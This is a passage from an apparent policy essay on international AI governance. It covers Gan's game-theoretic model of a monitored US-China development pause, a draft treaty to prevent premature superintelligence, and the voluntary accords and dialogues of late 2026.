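The EU could also reward members by inviting their officials to test models alongside the AI Office and by helping train their inspectors. It could offer them computing power too, since the Commission wants to support up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A university in Nairobi might value time on these machines much more than access to the AI Office's documents. However, most of the chips would probably come from Nvidia, so the United States could restrict this reward through its export rules.

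### A pause that two rivals could keep

The United States and China wouldn't need Europe's permission to make an agreement. Gan uses the same leader-and-follower model to study when two leading AI powers could keep such an agreement. A joint pause can last longer than the roughly 12 months the leader could manage alone, but either country might secretly resume research.

Gan gives each country the following payoffs, in arbitrary units:

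- 2.5 if both keep to the pause
- 1 if both race
- 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time
- 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats

If monitors find the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own research and both get 1. If they don't, the cheater gets 3.2. With a 32% chance of discovery, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as keeping to the agreement, so monitoring that achieves this chance is enough to deter cheating.

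Both countries also have to be willing to pay for it. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that. This gives Gan's condition:

cost to each country of monitoring that deters cheating ≤ what that country gains from cooperating

The cost of monitoring rises during the pause because both countries stop their research but keep adding chips. A follower that starts cheating later can catch up faster, so monitors have less time to detect the cheating and have to look harder for it.

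| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, and after that at least one country would rather race than pay it. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds through month 31.8. This version of the model stops applying then, even though monitoring is still affordable, because Gan assumes a planned pause of 36 months and a cheating follower no longer has time to catch up before the pause ends. If monitoring costs twice as much as in the main example, the countries never reach an agreement.

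If a country needs two months to restart its research after discovering cheating, the agreement holds only until month 10.9. If both sides promised to do equal amounts of safety research, that would extend it to month 25.5, because safer cooperation is worth more to each of them.

An agreement is harder to keep between closely matched countries. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for affordable monitoring in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the two could at least start a pause. So if China obtained many more chips, an agreement that would have worked earlier might fail even if American models were still six months ahead.

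These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. Even when the condition holds, both countries may race if each expects the other to. Monitoring that is barely enough to deter cheating still leaves a cheater with a 68% chance of success. A government that feared permanent military defeat would probably insist on better odds, which would cost more.

Fear of catastrophe can make countries want an agreement but also make them unwilling to enforce it. When Gan replaces the example's moderate risks with the much higher ones from the full scenario, racing becomes so dangerous that a leader who discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than resume racing. The follower knows this, so the threat to resume racing no longer deters it from cheating. After about six months of safety research, racing is safe enough for the threat to be believable again, and the agreement can hold from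 month 6.1 to month 10.4.

The cost of monitoring depends on technology that mostly isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras now if governments let them in. Less intrusive methods would take longer. One promising idea is to attach a secure processor to each chip to check what the chip is doing. They estimate that engineers could design and test this processor in under two years, then add it to existing chips. Most of the other methods they reviewed need years of research.

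The EU could make an agreement more likely, without giving up any AI capability of its own, by paying for verification research and publishing the results, as it could with safety tests. Halving the cost of monitoring lengthens the pause by almost 13 months in Gan's main example, and between well-matched rivals it can determine whether a pause starts at all. But Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Governments would also worry that foreign inspectors might learn military secrets, and cheaper equipment would do little to ease that worry unless it also revealed less.

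### A coalition that punishes outsiders

A pause by two countries eventually fails if a third keeps developing advanced AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States and China paused, the next closest country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and they want a halt that could last for decades.

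The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, so Europe's strictest rules today apply to models that nobody could train under the treaty. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research on better training methods. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a limit on computing alone would soon allow dangerous models.

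Countries that joined the agreement could get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Outsiders would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them, and could face economic sanctions. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

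In the example with 20 countries, an outsider received everything the coalition produced and contributed nothing. Under the treaty, an outsider that tried to develop superintelligence could lose its chips and its trade, and even face a military attack. These threats might work on a small country that depends on imported chips, but they would be much less believable against a nuclear power, because enforcing the treaty could start the kind of war it is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

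The draft treaty also requires the whole executive council to agree before a suspicious site is inspected. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other could still use its own intelligence services and treat the refusal as a warning. But a weaker country would have no veto unless it won a seat on the council, so it might see the treaty as a way for the two largest AI powers to keep their positions.

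They admit that governments are not ready for such a treaty and sketch how one could develop in five stages:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. They set up secure channels between officials, share confidential information about their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance.
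3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. They turn the limits into a treaty and put it into effect.
5. Members use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.

Scher and colleagues describe this as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. The early stages are plausible because they require little, but they impose no penalty on a country that stays out. Restrictions on outsiders would come with the treaty in the fourth stage, and by then other countries might have stockpiled chips. A coalition that expected this could start tracking chips in the first stage, as the plan suggests, and announce early what outsiders would eventually lose.

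### The arrangements of late 2026

The main new arrangements are much weaker than any of these proposals. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. No foreign government took part. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

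A few days earlier, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The next exchange was due by November, according to Axios. These arrangements resemble the first two stages of the plan above. A channel could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it sets no limit on either country's models, so there is nothing to monitor.

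The network of government AI safety institutes has more members but a narrower purpose. It began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Members have tested models together, and in December 2025 the network took a new name that refers to measurement, evaluation and science but not safety. For middle powers, it is the most practical form of cooperation in place, since a small institute can learn from the British and American ones. In January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for middle powers to work together more closely, including on AI, but his call does not give countries a reason to fear being left out.

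| Arrangement | Who takes part | What happens to those who stay out |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The US president and six companies | No legal penalty |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | No penalty |
| Network of safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at the start | They miss joint tests but can read published results |
| AI Act | Companies that sell in the EU | Companies can be fined or lose access to the market, but their governments face no penalty |
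| Carbon border levy, for comparison | Importers of certain goods into the EU | Exporters from countries without a carbon price face the full charge |

None of the AI arrangements in the table penalises a government for failing to regulate. The AI Act comes closest because it can bar a dangerous model from the EU market, but it treats developers the same whether their home country has strict laws or none.

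The United States penalises some countries by restricting their access to advanced chips, and in December 2025 it started Pax Silica, a partnership with allies including Japan and South Korea to secure the supply chains for chips and AI. These measures show that governments are willing to exclude outsiders from AI technology when they see a threat to their security. But access depends mainly on whether the United States trusts a country, and a government can't earn access by requiring its developers to test their models.
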